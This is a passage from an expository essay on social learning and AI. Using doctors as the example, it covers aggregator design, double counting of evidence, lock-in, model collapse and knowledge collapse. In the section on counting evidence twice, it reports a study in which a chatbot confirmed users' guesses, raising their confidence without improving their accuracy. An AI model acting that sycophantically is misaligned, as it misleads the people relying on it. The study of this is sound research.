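So far all doctors have had evidence on the same question. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two topics, each known first-hand to only one group. City doctors might see the side effects of a drug given only in large hospitals, while rural doctors see a tick-borne infection. A *local* aggregator covers one topic and learns only from the group that knows about it. That group also relies on it more than the other group does. A *global* aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics.

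Local aggregators improve learning on both topics at any speed of updating. Replacing them with a global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

In the proof, the true answer on each topic is 1, the informed group starts at 1 and the uninformed group starts at 0. If a global AI leads to a consensus that gives city doctors 70% of the influence, the profession believes 0.7 on the city topic and 0.3 on the rural one. The gaps from the truth are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1. The total is 1 however the developer sets the weights, and it is also 1 without any AI. Local aggregators reduce both gaps from their no-AI levels, which brings the total below 1, so a global AI can't match them on both topics.

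In the next table, persistence is 0.5 and links are again five times as likely within groups as between them. Everyone gives the single AI a weight of 0.3. The informed group gives each local AI a weight of 0.3, and the other group gives it 0.1.

| System | Gap on the city topic | Gap on the rural topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.241 | 0.759 |
| One global AI with proportional weights | 0.295 | 0.705 |
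| Two local AIs | 0.120 | 0.440 |
| One AI that learns each topic from the informed group | 0.101 | 0.317 |

The last row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the same formula. It shows that the advantage comes from matching the training data to the topic, which one system can do as well as two. Acemoglu and colleagues rule out a single system that does this by assuming that a global AI uses one set of weights for everything. A current language model probably falls in between. It answers a question about tick bites mainly from text about tick bites, much of which rural doctors may have written. But if a city hospital's website also discusses ticks, the model won't necessarily give more weight to the rural doctors' first-hand reports.

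The comparison also favours local systems by assuming that they learn from the people who know. If the AI for the city topic learned only from rural doctors, and everyone relied on it with a weight of 0.3, the gap on that topic would rise from 0.241 to 0.683. The informed group is obvious for some topics, but often not for a new side effect, because the evidence lies with whichever doctors happened to see the affected patients. For example, a specialist society's AI might learn from liver specialists while the first odd blood tests were turning up in general practice.

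Much of the result also depends on the starting belief of 0. The model treats doctors who know nothing about ticks as if they firmly reported that the answer was 0, and averaging then dilutes the truth. Real doctors can say that they don't know. If uninformed doctors passed on no estimate until they had heard one, every belief being shared would come from the informed group, and in this example both gaps would vanish, with or without an AI. But people who use an AI may be less willing to leave a question blank, as Marcoccia and colleagues found with questions about films.

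### When evidence keeps arriving

In this model, people receive all their private evidence at the start. Slow updating helps because the AI's first output summarises what people believed before they used it, and a slow AI keeps repeating that summary while people's beliefs drift towards the majority's. Anything else that kept those early beliefs available, such as a dated archive, could help too.

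Real doctors go on seeing patients, so they keep getting new information. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) describes a model by Jadbabaie and colleagues in which new information never stops arriving. If the network is sufficiently connected, this is enough to overcome the influence of any one person. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) studies a related rule, in which people listen to others in every round but also return to their own first opinion. DeGroot's rule is the special case in which they give that first opinion no further weight.

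Combining this rule with the AI model changes the result about speed. Suppose each doctor always gives 10% of the weight to what their own patients showed and divides the other 90% between colleagues and the AI as before. The groups no longer fully agree, so the natural measure is the gap between the average belief and the benchmark. Without AI, this gap is 0.071. It falls to 0.036 if both groups have a reliance of 0.3 and the training weights are proportional. If city doctors have a reliance of 0.1 and rural doctors 0.5, it rises to 0.117.

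These figures are the same at every persistence, because however slowly the AI updates, its output eventually matches the current average of its training data and its first output no longer matters. So when doctors keep drawing on their own evidence but people use the AI unevenly, slow updating delays the outcome without changing it. To change it, the developer would have to change the training weights.

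Slow updating is also a drawback when the facts change. Suppose the manufacturer alters the drug, and new cases shift every doctor's estimate at once. An AI with a persistence of 0.9 needs seven updates to move halfway to the new estimate and 22 to cover nine tenths of the distance. With a persistence of 0.5, it needs one update and four updates respectively. Until the AI catches up, it pulls everyone who relies on it back towards the old answer.

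Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) model this conflict in *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*. People in the model see a sample of past actions and can also get a signal about the current state, sometimes at a cost. The society can stay responsive only if people regularly act on fresh information. This sharply limits what anyone can learn from other people's past actions, even when the chance that the state will change is tiny.

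Simple averaging also works less well when the state changes. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (2011) extends DeGroot's rule to a changing state, with people getting new signals each period. Their estimates follow the state but always keep some error. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) adds that people then need to account for the past information their neighbours' estimates share, which DeGroot's rule never does. Doctors who all use one AI would have even more shared information to account for.

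The right persistence therefore depends on the kind of medical knowledge. Slow updates are fine for the anatomy of the liver but not for a warning about a contaminated batch. An assistant that looks up new text when it answers, as some medical assistants do, behaves more like a model with low persistence even if its developer rarely retrains it.

### Whether people and AI systems really average

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran experiments on how people learn from their neighbours, with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students in Mexico. Assuming that some people reason by Bayes' rule and others follow a simpler rule like DeGroot's, they estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. Naive averaging therefore describes some populations much better than others, and educated professionals may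 be closer to the students. Golub and Jackson cite earlier experiments on networks of three people, who often updated well but had trouble with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin, and text from an AI presents both difficulties.

The model also simplifies by keeping the weights fixed, so people's reliance on the AI never changes. A doctor who catches an assistant in several mistakes will probably trust it less. As a next step, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting people choose how much to rely on different systems.

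There is less reason to think that an AI simply averages what people believe. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models that exchange written statements over several rounds follow DeGroot's rule, which predicts that their final beliefs will be a weighted average of their starting ones. The models' final beliefs depended very little on their starting beliefs. These models were talking to each other, rather than one model learning from a population, but the result suggests that a model's own leanings can displace the opinions it takes in.

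Even a small leaning of this kind would change the long-run result. Suppose the AI puts 90% of its updating weight on people's current beliefs and 10% on a fixed answer that never responds to evidence. In the basic model, private evidence arrives only once, so nothing permanently counteracts the fixed answer, and everyone eventually adopts it. With a reliance of 0.3 and a persistence of 0.5, the profession moves halfway to the fixed answer in about 36 rounds. If the fixed answer has a weight of only 1%, this takes about 370 rounds, but everyone still adopts it in the end. Doctors who kept giving weight to their own patients' results would not fully adopt the fixed answer.

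## Counting the same evidence twice

Hearing the same finding repeatedly can make people more confident in it, an effect that DeGroot's rule leaves out. Suppose a blood test makes a doctor 70% sure that a drug is harmful. The doctor tells an AI assistant, which has no evidence of its own and answers that harm is about 70% likely. If the doctor treats this as an independent second opinion, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 84%. The doctor then reports the new figure, the assistant repeats it, and the doctor combines it with the blood test again. The belief rises to 93%, then 97%, and passes 99% two exchanges later, even though the blood test is still the only evidence.

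The result depends on how much weight the doctor gives the assistant. At full weight, each exchange adds another blood test's worth of evidence, so the total grows without limit. At half weight, the first answer adds half a test, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. The total, including the original test, never exceeds two tests, so the doctor never becomes more than 84% sure.

An assistant can have the same effect without repeating anything, if it picks examples that fit what the user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that a user who takes such examples for a fair sample grows surer of their first guess but comes no closer to the truth. They also asked 557 people to find the rule behind a sequence of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. When the chatbot showed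 random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% did with an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot, close to the 8.4% who did when the chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots told to agree with them. More people dropped out of the group shown random even numbers than out of the others, but if they had all stayed and failed, about a quarter of that group would still have found the rule.

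### Persuasion bias and naive herding

Economists described this error long before chatbots. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) called people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear *persuasion bias*. In their model, a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. *Influential listeners*, an experiment by Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), found that people also gain influence by listening to many others. An assistant that learns from most of a profession and answers most of that profession's questions has both advantages.

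Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, studied what happens when people act in sequence and treat each earlier action as if it reflected only the private signal of the person who took it. Suppose doctors announce one after another exactly how likely they think harm is. The latest announcement already includes all the earlier ones, so a careful doctor needs only that one, but a naive doctor adds them all up. The third doctor then counts the first doctor's test twice, the fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. The first test makes up half the total weight however long the line grows.

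Eyster and Rabin simulated this with signals of unlimited strength, like those in the second version of the blood test in the discussion of cascades. Careful people would eventually learn the truth, but naive ones became certain of the wrong answer about 11% of the time. By comparison, someone who starts at even odds and applies Bayes' rule correctly has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. Even if three naive people take turns for ever and get a new signal each turn, they can all settle on the wrong answer, although each would have found the right one alone.

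If Beth and Carl have both read Amir's report, a reader who adds their beliefs together counts Amir's evidence twice and must subtract it once to avoid the error. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) shows that most realistic patterns of who observes whom call for such corrections. In one example, doctors see what their colleagues prescribe but not how the patients fare. A good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. A rational doctor should give up on a drug after it fails their first six patients, even if 32 earlier doctors kept prescribing it, because most of those doctors were only copying. The paper suggests that such mistakes might explain why doctors treated syphilis with mercury for some 400 years, though it adds that the evidence on whether mercury worked is hard to judge.

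In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) tested whether people correct for double counting. Each participant received a whole number and tried to state the sum of that number and the numbers of everyone who had gone before. When people went one at a time, they only had to add their number to the last entry, and 75% did so. When four people went at once in each round, those in the third round had to add up the second-round entries and subtract three times the first-round ones. Only about 35% subtracted at all. In most of these games, the final entries were about ten times too extreme, and participants would on average have earned more by ignoring everyone else. Doctors who ask the same assistant in the same month and then write separate notes are closer to this second arrangement.

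### When recycled confidence outgrows the evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of double counting with N − 1 users and one AI. They all try to estimate the same unknown number, such as the rate of liver injuries. Each user takes a new noisy measurement in every round. Users also tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are, and the AI combines these beliefs and sends back the result.

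Confidence in this model is precision, the reciprocal of variance. If one measurement counts as one unit, a user's own evidence after t rounds is worth t units. The AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A value of 1 takes the statement at face value, and 0.1 discounts it tenfold. If the AI has no measurements of its own, the rules are

user's confidence(t + 1) = (t + 1) + λ₂ × AI's confidence(t)

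AI's confidence(t + 1) = λ₁ × sum of users' confidence(t)

Confidence takes two rounds to travel from the users to the AI and back, and it returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The returning confidence shrinks with each round trip if this product is below 1, as it was for the doctor who gave the assistant half weight, and grows if the product is above 1. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate approaches the truth when the product is at most 1, but the group becomes certain of a false value when it is above 1.

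This happens because a user's own evidence grows by one unit per round, while recycled confidence grows by a constant percentage. New measurements make up a shrinking share of the total until they no longer move the estimate. The next table applies the two rules to 100 users. The last two columns show how many measurements would justify each user's confidence.

| Rounds | Measurements by one user | Measurements by all users | Confidence if the product is 0.9 | Confidence if the product is 1.1 |
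|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 330 | 1,660 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 820 | 24,600 |
| 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,820 | 3.0 million |

When the product is 1.1, users are at first less confident than the group's combined evidence justifies, because they and the AI discount each other heavily. By round 200, they are about 150 times too confident.

In this theorem, a "false" value is any value that isn't exactly right, even one that is very close. With 100 users and a product of 1.1, the estimate the group locks in on is about as accurate as an average of 4,200 independent measurements, so its typical error is only 1.5% of the error in a single measurement. Lock-in does serious damage if the early measurements share an error or if the facts change later. For instance, if the first patients all took tablets from one contaminated batch, or the manufacturer later altered the drug, the doctors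 would keep their early answer no matter how many new patients they saw.

### Does the AI add its users up or average them?

With 100 users, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold, and with 10,000 users, 0.01 is enough. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the condition relatively weak. But these figures assume that the AI gives each user the same weight no matter how many users there are, so it grows more confident simply because more people talk to it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

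Suppose instead that the AI's total trust in its users is always 1. Each user then gets a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the product is λ₂. Lock-in now requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, regardless of how many people there are.

Ordinary training on text seems closer to this second case. A language model learns which statements are common in its data. If 90% of the notes read "unrelated", it learns roughly that proportion whether there are one thousand notes or ten thousand. The training weights in the averaging model work this way too, since they add up to 1. If doctors gave the AI half as much weight as themselves, as participants did on average in the news-story experiment, the product would be about 0.5, well below the threshold. Some participants trusted the AI more, but only users' average trust matters if the AI weights all users equally.

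Other features of AI systems come closer to adding up people's views. An assistant that searches medical notes might report that 300 doctors found no link with the drug, and a reader could take this as 300 separate findings. Training can also turn a slight majority into a strong one, as it did with Glickman and Sharot's face classifier. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate λ₁ or λ₂ for any real system, and they mention forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

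### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested whether lock-in could occur in ordinary language by giving 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano opinions on four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, every copy consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then restated its own view. After 200 rounds, opinions that had started divided were bunched near one end of the scale on all four topics.

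The set-up made this result likely. Under the instructions, the authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, which tends to reduce variety, and the simulated users had to take an unambiguous stance, which favours extremes. Every participant was the same model, so that model's leanings may have determined where the group ended up. The simulated users received no new evidence, and the topics were matters of opinion, so the simulation couldn't test whether a group would keep a false belief despite the facts.

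Qiu and colleagues then analyzed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas at the top and specific ones at the bottom. Their main measure of variety is based on how large a branch is needed to contain two concepts picked at random. It runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

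If people and models reinforce each other's ideas, variety should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. In a separate analysis of the heaviest 1% of users, variety was lower after each update on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On those two it was about 0.1, apparently in standard deviations, which is a small effect.

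Some results point the other way. Over the whole year, variety in value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A measure based on the spread of topics turned upwards after one of the three updates, but the change was not quite statistically significant.

A new version can also change what people talk about without any feedback loop. People may bring it different tasks because it is better at them, or move some of their work from one model to another. The GPT-4 data have a four-month gap, and with only three dates, anything else that changed around the same time could produce a similar pattern. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. WildChat contains only what people typed, so a narrower range of topics doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether they mistook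 an echo for confirmation.

### How model collapse differs

Lock-in requires people to adopt an AI's answers, but model collapse can happen without that, when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their result: rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed. Sampling alone can cause this. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing is missing from about 37% of samples of a thousand. A model trained on such a sample may never produce the event, and then later models can't learn it from that model's output.

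Whether this threatens real systems depends largely on what developers do with the old data. Suppose a "model" is just an estimated average, and each generation produces as many new data points as there were real ones at the start. If the new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, and by the tenth the variance is ten times the original. If the new data join the old, each generation has a larger stock to learn from, and the kth adds only 1/k² as much. The total is

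1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, likewise concludes that keeping the original data alongside the synthetic data avoids collapse instead of merely delaying it. Real data don't even have to remain a fixed share of the total. In this example, their share shrinks towards zero while the error stays bounded, a point that *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) makes about accumulating data in general.

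*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, but it defines collapse differently. It finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing, and *Context Collapse* reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can be enough to cause it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on the mixture with one trained on real data alone. It also assumes that the synthetic data differ systematically from the real data. More data of the same kind don't remove a systematic difference, so a model's errors can stop growing and still be larger than they would have been with real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also defines collapse by comparison with the same amount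 of natural data.

Later work mostly examines when collapse happens. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that training on model output doesn't by itself determine whether collapse occurs, because stability also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data developers keep and how the sample size changes. *Context Collapse* cites an assessment that many of the catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training set-ups.

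Keeping old human data would preserve decades of radiology reports, but that data contains nothing about a drug launched this year. Every record of that drug may come from doctors who had already asked an assistant. Text written by a person isn't necessarily independent evidence either. A developer who removed all AI-written text would still keep any note where a doctor had typed out the assistant's opinion as their own.

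### Teaching a model to recognise a copy

A model could avoid double counting if it could tell which reports repeat others. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* with two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The models read sets of reports, each identified as a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one, and judged how likely a statement was to be true.

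After conventional training on examples with the correct probabilities, the models still treated copies much like new evidence. When eight reports in a row passed on one observation, the models' odds shifted by a factor of about three, although they shouldn't have moved at all. Huang and colleagues then trained the models on matched sets of reports, penalising them if a copy changed their answer or if a new observation changed it by the wrong amount. This reduced the shift to a factor of about 1.1, and the models still responded to new evidence. The training also cut the errors by 65% to 91% in a simulated loop where a more confident model led people to repeat its answers more often.

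The reports in these tests included their sources, which doctors' notes rarely do, so the models didn't have to work out where any report came from.

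## Who still gathers first-hand evidence when answers are cheap

So far, we have assumed that every doctor has a private signal. In practice, someone has to order the blood test, and a doctor who already has an answer may not bother. Economists and anthropologists studied this problem decades before AI assistants existed.

### Prices that reveal everything

Hayek relied on prices to convey knowledge scattered among many people. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices can't convey all of it if the knowledge costs money to gather. Suppose research on the tin market is expensive, and the price of tin reveals everything the researchers find. A trader who only looks at the price then knows as much as one who paid for research, so nobody pays. But if nobody does research, the price reveals nothing, and research becomes profitable again. In their model, the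 market settles between these extremes. Random changes in supply make the price just unreliable enough for informed traders to earn back the cost of their research.

The argument applies only partly to doctors, because they don't gain from knowing something their colleagues don't. They order a blood test to help the patient. But the test is worth ordering only if it is likely to improve on the assistant's answer, and that will be true less often as the assistant conveys more of what other doctors have found.

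### Copying in a changing world

The anthropologist Alan Rogers found a similar problem with copying in 1988. In his model, people live in an environment that changes from time to time. They can copy someone else or work out the best behaviour themselves, which takes more effort. Copiers do better while most people still learn for themselves. As copying spreads, fewer people notice changes and more of the copied behaviour is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do exactly as well as people who learn for themselves. Those people do no better than they would if copying were impossible, so in the end nobody does, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*.

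Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people in an environment where the best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who had adopted the best behaviour had a 93% chance of surviving to the next step, and the others had an 85% chance. Learning alone succeeded 66% of the time, but a 5% penalty lowered the effective success rate to 62.7%. Multiplying this by the 93% survival rate gives 58%, the long-run share of people with the best behaviour when everyone learns alone.

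The next version of the model included an AI that anyone could consult without penalty. After each step, the AI updated to match the average of the whole population. The long-run share was still 0.58, even when learning from other people carried a higher penalty or was less reliable than learning from the AI.

They also tried several ways of raising the share. Withdrawing the AI whenever people would do better learning alone made them rely on it much less, but the share remained at 0.58. The share rose when people consulted the AI and then learned for themselves if its answer was wrong, though it rose less in a fast-changing world. It also rose when the AI could investigate the world itself successfully and with little effort. An AI whose investigations took little effort but were often wrong did harm unless people checked its answers. Frequent updates helped only up to a point, and very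 rare ones were harmful, especially when the world changed quickly.

In another version, each use of the AI cut a person's own chance of learning successfully by a tenth. A population that checked the AI's answers then did worse than one that checked them without losing skill. But when people could also learn from each other, though this took more effort, they gradually stopped using the AI and the population did well again.

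### How accurate an assistant can stay

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) solves a similar model exactly. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, minus c = 0.3 for people who find it out themselves. These people are always right, so they net 0.7. People who ask the assistant have nothing subtracted and are right as often as it is. While it is right more than 70% of the time, asking is worth more on average, and more people switch to it.

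But the developer trains each version on what people write, and people who only asked write what the previous version told them. Let f be the share of the text that comes from people who found out, and let u be the share of facts that change between versions. If the assistant copies text perfectly, its accuracy a follows

a(t+1) = (1 − u) × (f + (1 − f)a(t))

People stop switching once accuracy has fallen to 1 − c, or 70%. At that point,

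f = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

If 5% of facts change between versions, about 12% of people still gather first-hand evidence, and everyone ends up with a payoff of 0.7, the same as without an assistant. Making evidence easier to gather can keep the assistant's accuracy above 70%. More data or a better design can't, because people respond by gathering less evidence themselves.

When a model's training text includes its own writing, more people have to find things out for themselves. If half of the text came straight from the model, that share would be about 25% of people instead of 12%. In a simulation where the model always stated the majority view in its training text, its answers took longer to reflect a changed fact, and the share of fresh text needed rose from 12% to 32%.

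The strict paradox depends on everyone facing the same cost of gathering evidence. Le also lets this cost vary evenly across people between 0 and 0.6, with the model writing 30% of the text. The assistant is then right 81% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.84 instead of 0.70. People who can easily find out for themselves do so and are no worse off, while everyone else gains. Medicine has such differences too, since a liver specialist can investigate an odd blood test more easily than a general practitioner can.

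Checking an assistant's answers can also help if it is easy enough. In Le's model, checking must cost less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 here. If it costs 0.05, accuracy and the average payoff both settle at 93%. A doctor can often check an answer easily by reading the trial it cites. But if the question is whether a new drug is harming this patient's liver, checking the answer takes the same blood test as finding out directly. Easy checks therefore help least with the rare side effects that published trials missed.

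Le tested the effect of outdated copies by training a small language model, OPT-125m, on facts about 2,000 fictional people and the cities they lived in. In one test, 40% of the people moved between generations of the model, and 30% of each generation's training text was up to date, with the rest coming from the previous model. The model named a person's former city for 8% of people when each generation started from the original model, and for 21% when it built on the previous generation. The rate was at most 3% when all the text was up to date. Le didn't test how real users would change their behaviour, so the equilibrium remains theoretical.

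### When cheap answers leave people worse off

In Rogers' model, someone who learns first-hand loses nothing when others copy. This changes if people depend on each other's work. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model pairs of people who produce something together and share the benefit. In one of their examples, a person gives up 2 units to do their part by hand, and each partner gains 2.25. If both work by hand, each gains 4.5 in total and is left with 2.5. A person who uses AI gives up only 1.5 and at first produces work of the same quality, but that quality falls as more people use AI and developers train it on the results.

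In the long run, half the people use AI, and the work they produce with it is now worth only 1.75 to each partner. Both methods then leave people with 2.25 on average, less than before AI arrived. Baumann and colleagues prove that this loss always occurs when people would have done the task without AI and some still do it by hand in the long run. Those who work by hand lose because some of their partners now contribute less, and AI users do no better than those who work by hand. In the model, AI never causes a loss on tasks that nobody would have done without it.

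The result depends on quality falling steeply enough as use grows. Work on model collapse suggests that keeping the old human data would prevent much of that fall where facts are stable.

Cheap answers may also leave out rare knowledge. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve with rare ideas in its tails. In each round, 25 simulated people could pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that never fell more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, or not invest at all. The public estimated the curve from the latest 100 samples. Peterson measured the distance between this estimate and the true curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when prices were equal, 0.22 when AI samples were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

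In these runs, each new generation assumed that public knowledge was complete and searched only within it. Without new generations, the public still lost rare knowledge, but the loss didn't keep growing. The public also lost less when people noticed more quickly how valuable rare knowledge had become, and very little when the AI covered two standard deviations on each side. So the size of the effect depends on how much an AI leaves out, which the simulation assumes rather than measures.

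### Knowledge as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies what happens when people contribute to common knowledge only as a by-product of solving their own problems. People in this model choose how much evidence to gather, unlike those in the averaging model Acemoglu also worked on.

People in the model need *general knowledge*, which is useful to everyone in a community, such as how often a drug harms the liver. They also need to know about their own case, such as how one patient is reacting to the drug. A doctor who examines a patient closely learns about the case and also learns a little about the drug. The doctor benefits immediately from learning about the case, but learning about the drug mostly helps other doctors later, so it gives this doctor no reason to work harder.

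AI advice about the case therefore helps the doctor treat the patient but reduces the reward for a close examination. The doctor makes less effort, so less general knowledge reaches the pool.

To put this into numbers, let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of what a doctor knows about the case. As in the lock-in model, precision is the reciprocal of variance. If the doctor starts with a precision of 1 about the case, makes an effort e and gets AI advice of precision τ, then

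Y = 1 + e + τ

An estimate is good enough if its error is less than 1. With normally distributed errors, the chance of this is P(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1 for general knowledge and P(Y) for the case, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version of the model, treatment succeeds only if both estimates are good enough. The doctor chooses the effort that maximises

P(X)P(Y) − eᵏ/k

The second term is the cost of effort. The exponent k (which Acemoglu and colleagues write as α) determines how quickly extra effort becomes harder. Effort is more worthwhile when general knowledge is good, because understanding a case is then more useful, and less worthwhile when the AI already gives good advice about the case.

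General knowledge then changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + Le(t)) + D

Le is what everyone's effort adds to general knowledge, and L is larger when more people share their findings. D is the uncertainty that builds up as the facts change, for example when new diseases and treatments appear. Without effort, general knowledge would gradually go out of date.

### Why better advice first helps and then harms

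The next table uses these equations, with D = 0.1, L = 100 and k = 2, to show where the community settles in the long run. Welfare is the chance of successful treatment minus the cost of effort.

| Precision of the AI's advice | Case estimate good enough | General knowledge good enough | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 73% | 99% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 85% | 99% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 96% | 95% | 0.91 |
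| 5 | 99% | 87% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 52% | 0.52 |

At first, better advice corrects many mistakes about individual cases, and general knowledge is so plentiful that losing some of it hardly matters. At a precision of 3, the case estimate is already good enough 96% of the time, so better advice can prevent few further mistakes. General knowledge is also scarcer by then, so each further loss causes more mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know about their case beforehand, welfare has a single peak as the AI's accuracy rises. In some settings, welfare is highest with no AI.

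As with deference, the choice that is best for each doctor harms the group, but here the harm comes later, when all doctors have less general knowledge to work with. The peak in welfare is the basis for the paper's proposal to cap AI accuracy.

### When general knowledge can collapse

General knowledge declines gradually in the table, but it can also collapse abruptly if effort responds very strongly to its reward. The *elasticity of effort*, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, equals 1/(k − 1) in this model. *Knowledge collapse*, a long-run state in which no general knowledge remains, becomes a trap when this elasticity is above 4, meaning k − 1 is below 1/4.

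The number 4 comes from comparing how fast effort and the loss of knowledge fall as the stock of general knowledge, X, shrinks, when X is already small. Changing facts then remove about DX² from the stock each period, so halving X cuts this loss to a quarter. Halving X also divides P(X), and with it the reward for effort, by about √2. At an elasticity of 4, effort falls by a factor of (√2)⁴ = 4, the same factor as the loss. At a higher elasticity, effort falls faster than the loss and a small stock gradually disappears, while at a lower elasticity it grows back.

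When the elasticity is above 4, the model also has an accuracy threshold. If the AI's advice is more accurate than this threshold, the community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start. If the advice is less accurate, the community loses all its general knowledge only if the amount falls below a tipping point.

In one example, k = 1.2, the elasticity is 5, and L is raised so that the community has the same general knowledge without AI as in the table. Welfare is 0.68 without AI and peaks at about 0.73 when the advice has a precision of 0.4. It then falls to 0.45 as precision approaches 0.78, and drops to zero beyond that. At this threshold, the case estimate is good enough only 82% of the time, so the AI can cause a collapse without being nearly perfect. The trap is less of a threat well below the threshold. At a precision of 0.5, the community settles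 at X = 3.1, and X would have to fall to about 0.02 before the downward spiral began.

Sharing findings more widely always raises welfare in the basic model and raises the threshold of accuracy a community can withstand. But in very large communities, this threshold grows only with the logarithm of the community's size. At k = 1.2, each tenfold increase in size eventually adds about 0.9 to the threshold.

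AI may also help people pool what they know, for instance by summarising thousands of case reports. In an extension of the model, general knowledge still disappears as AI advice approaches perfection unless pooling improves fast enough. At k = 2, the same effort would have to add about 65% more to the pool for each unit of precision the advice gains.

### Is knowing one's own case worthless without general knowledge?

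The basic model assumes that doctors need general medical knowledge to use advice about a particular patient. This is often untrue for an individual doctor, who can follow an assistant's advice to stop the tablets and repeat the test in a week without knowing how the drug affects the liver. But the advice itself has to draw on general knowledge. If the assistant relies on the same pool of knowledge as everyone else, it can have detailed information about the patient and still give bad advice because nobody has discovered that the drug is harmful.

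Knowing about a particular case is sometimes useful even without general knowledge. If a patient's liver tests worsen every time a drug is restarted, the doctor should stop the drug, whatever is known about other patients. If such knowledge is always worth at least a little on its own, some effort to gather it remains worthwhile, and general knowledge can no longer disappear entirely.

However, the remaining effort may be tiny. If the reward for effort falls to a tenth of its usual level, people with an elasticity of 1 still put in about a tenth of their usual effort, while people with an elasticity of 5 put in about a hundred-thousandth. Without this assumption, effort no longer falls to exactly zero, but a highly responsive community isn't much safer.

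### How strongly does effort respond?

With an elasticity above 4, a 10% fall in the reward for examining patients closely would reduce effort by more than a third, and halving the reward would reduce it by more than 90%. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity, although the possibility of a collapse trap depends on it, and expect it to differ widely between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers also make an effort because of licensing, liability and reputation, which still matter when an assistant gives a good answer.

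Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, can make effort less elastic. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) concludes that where learning is "sticky" in this way, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it. But required training doesn't guarantee every kind of effort, since a licensed doctor can still decide that one more blood test isn't worth the trouble.

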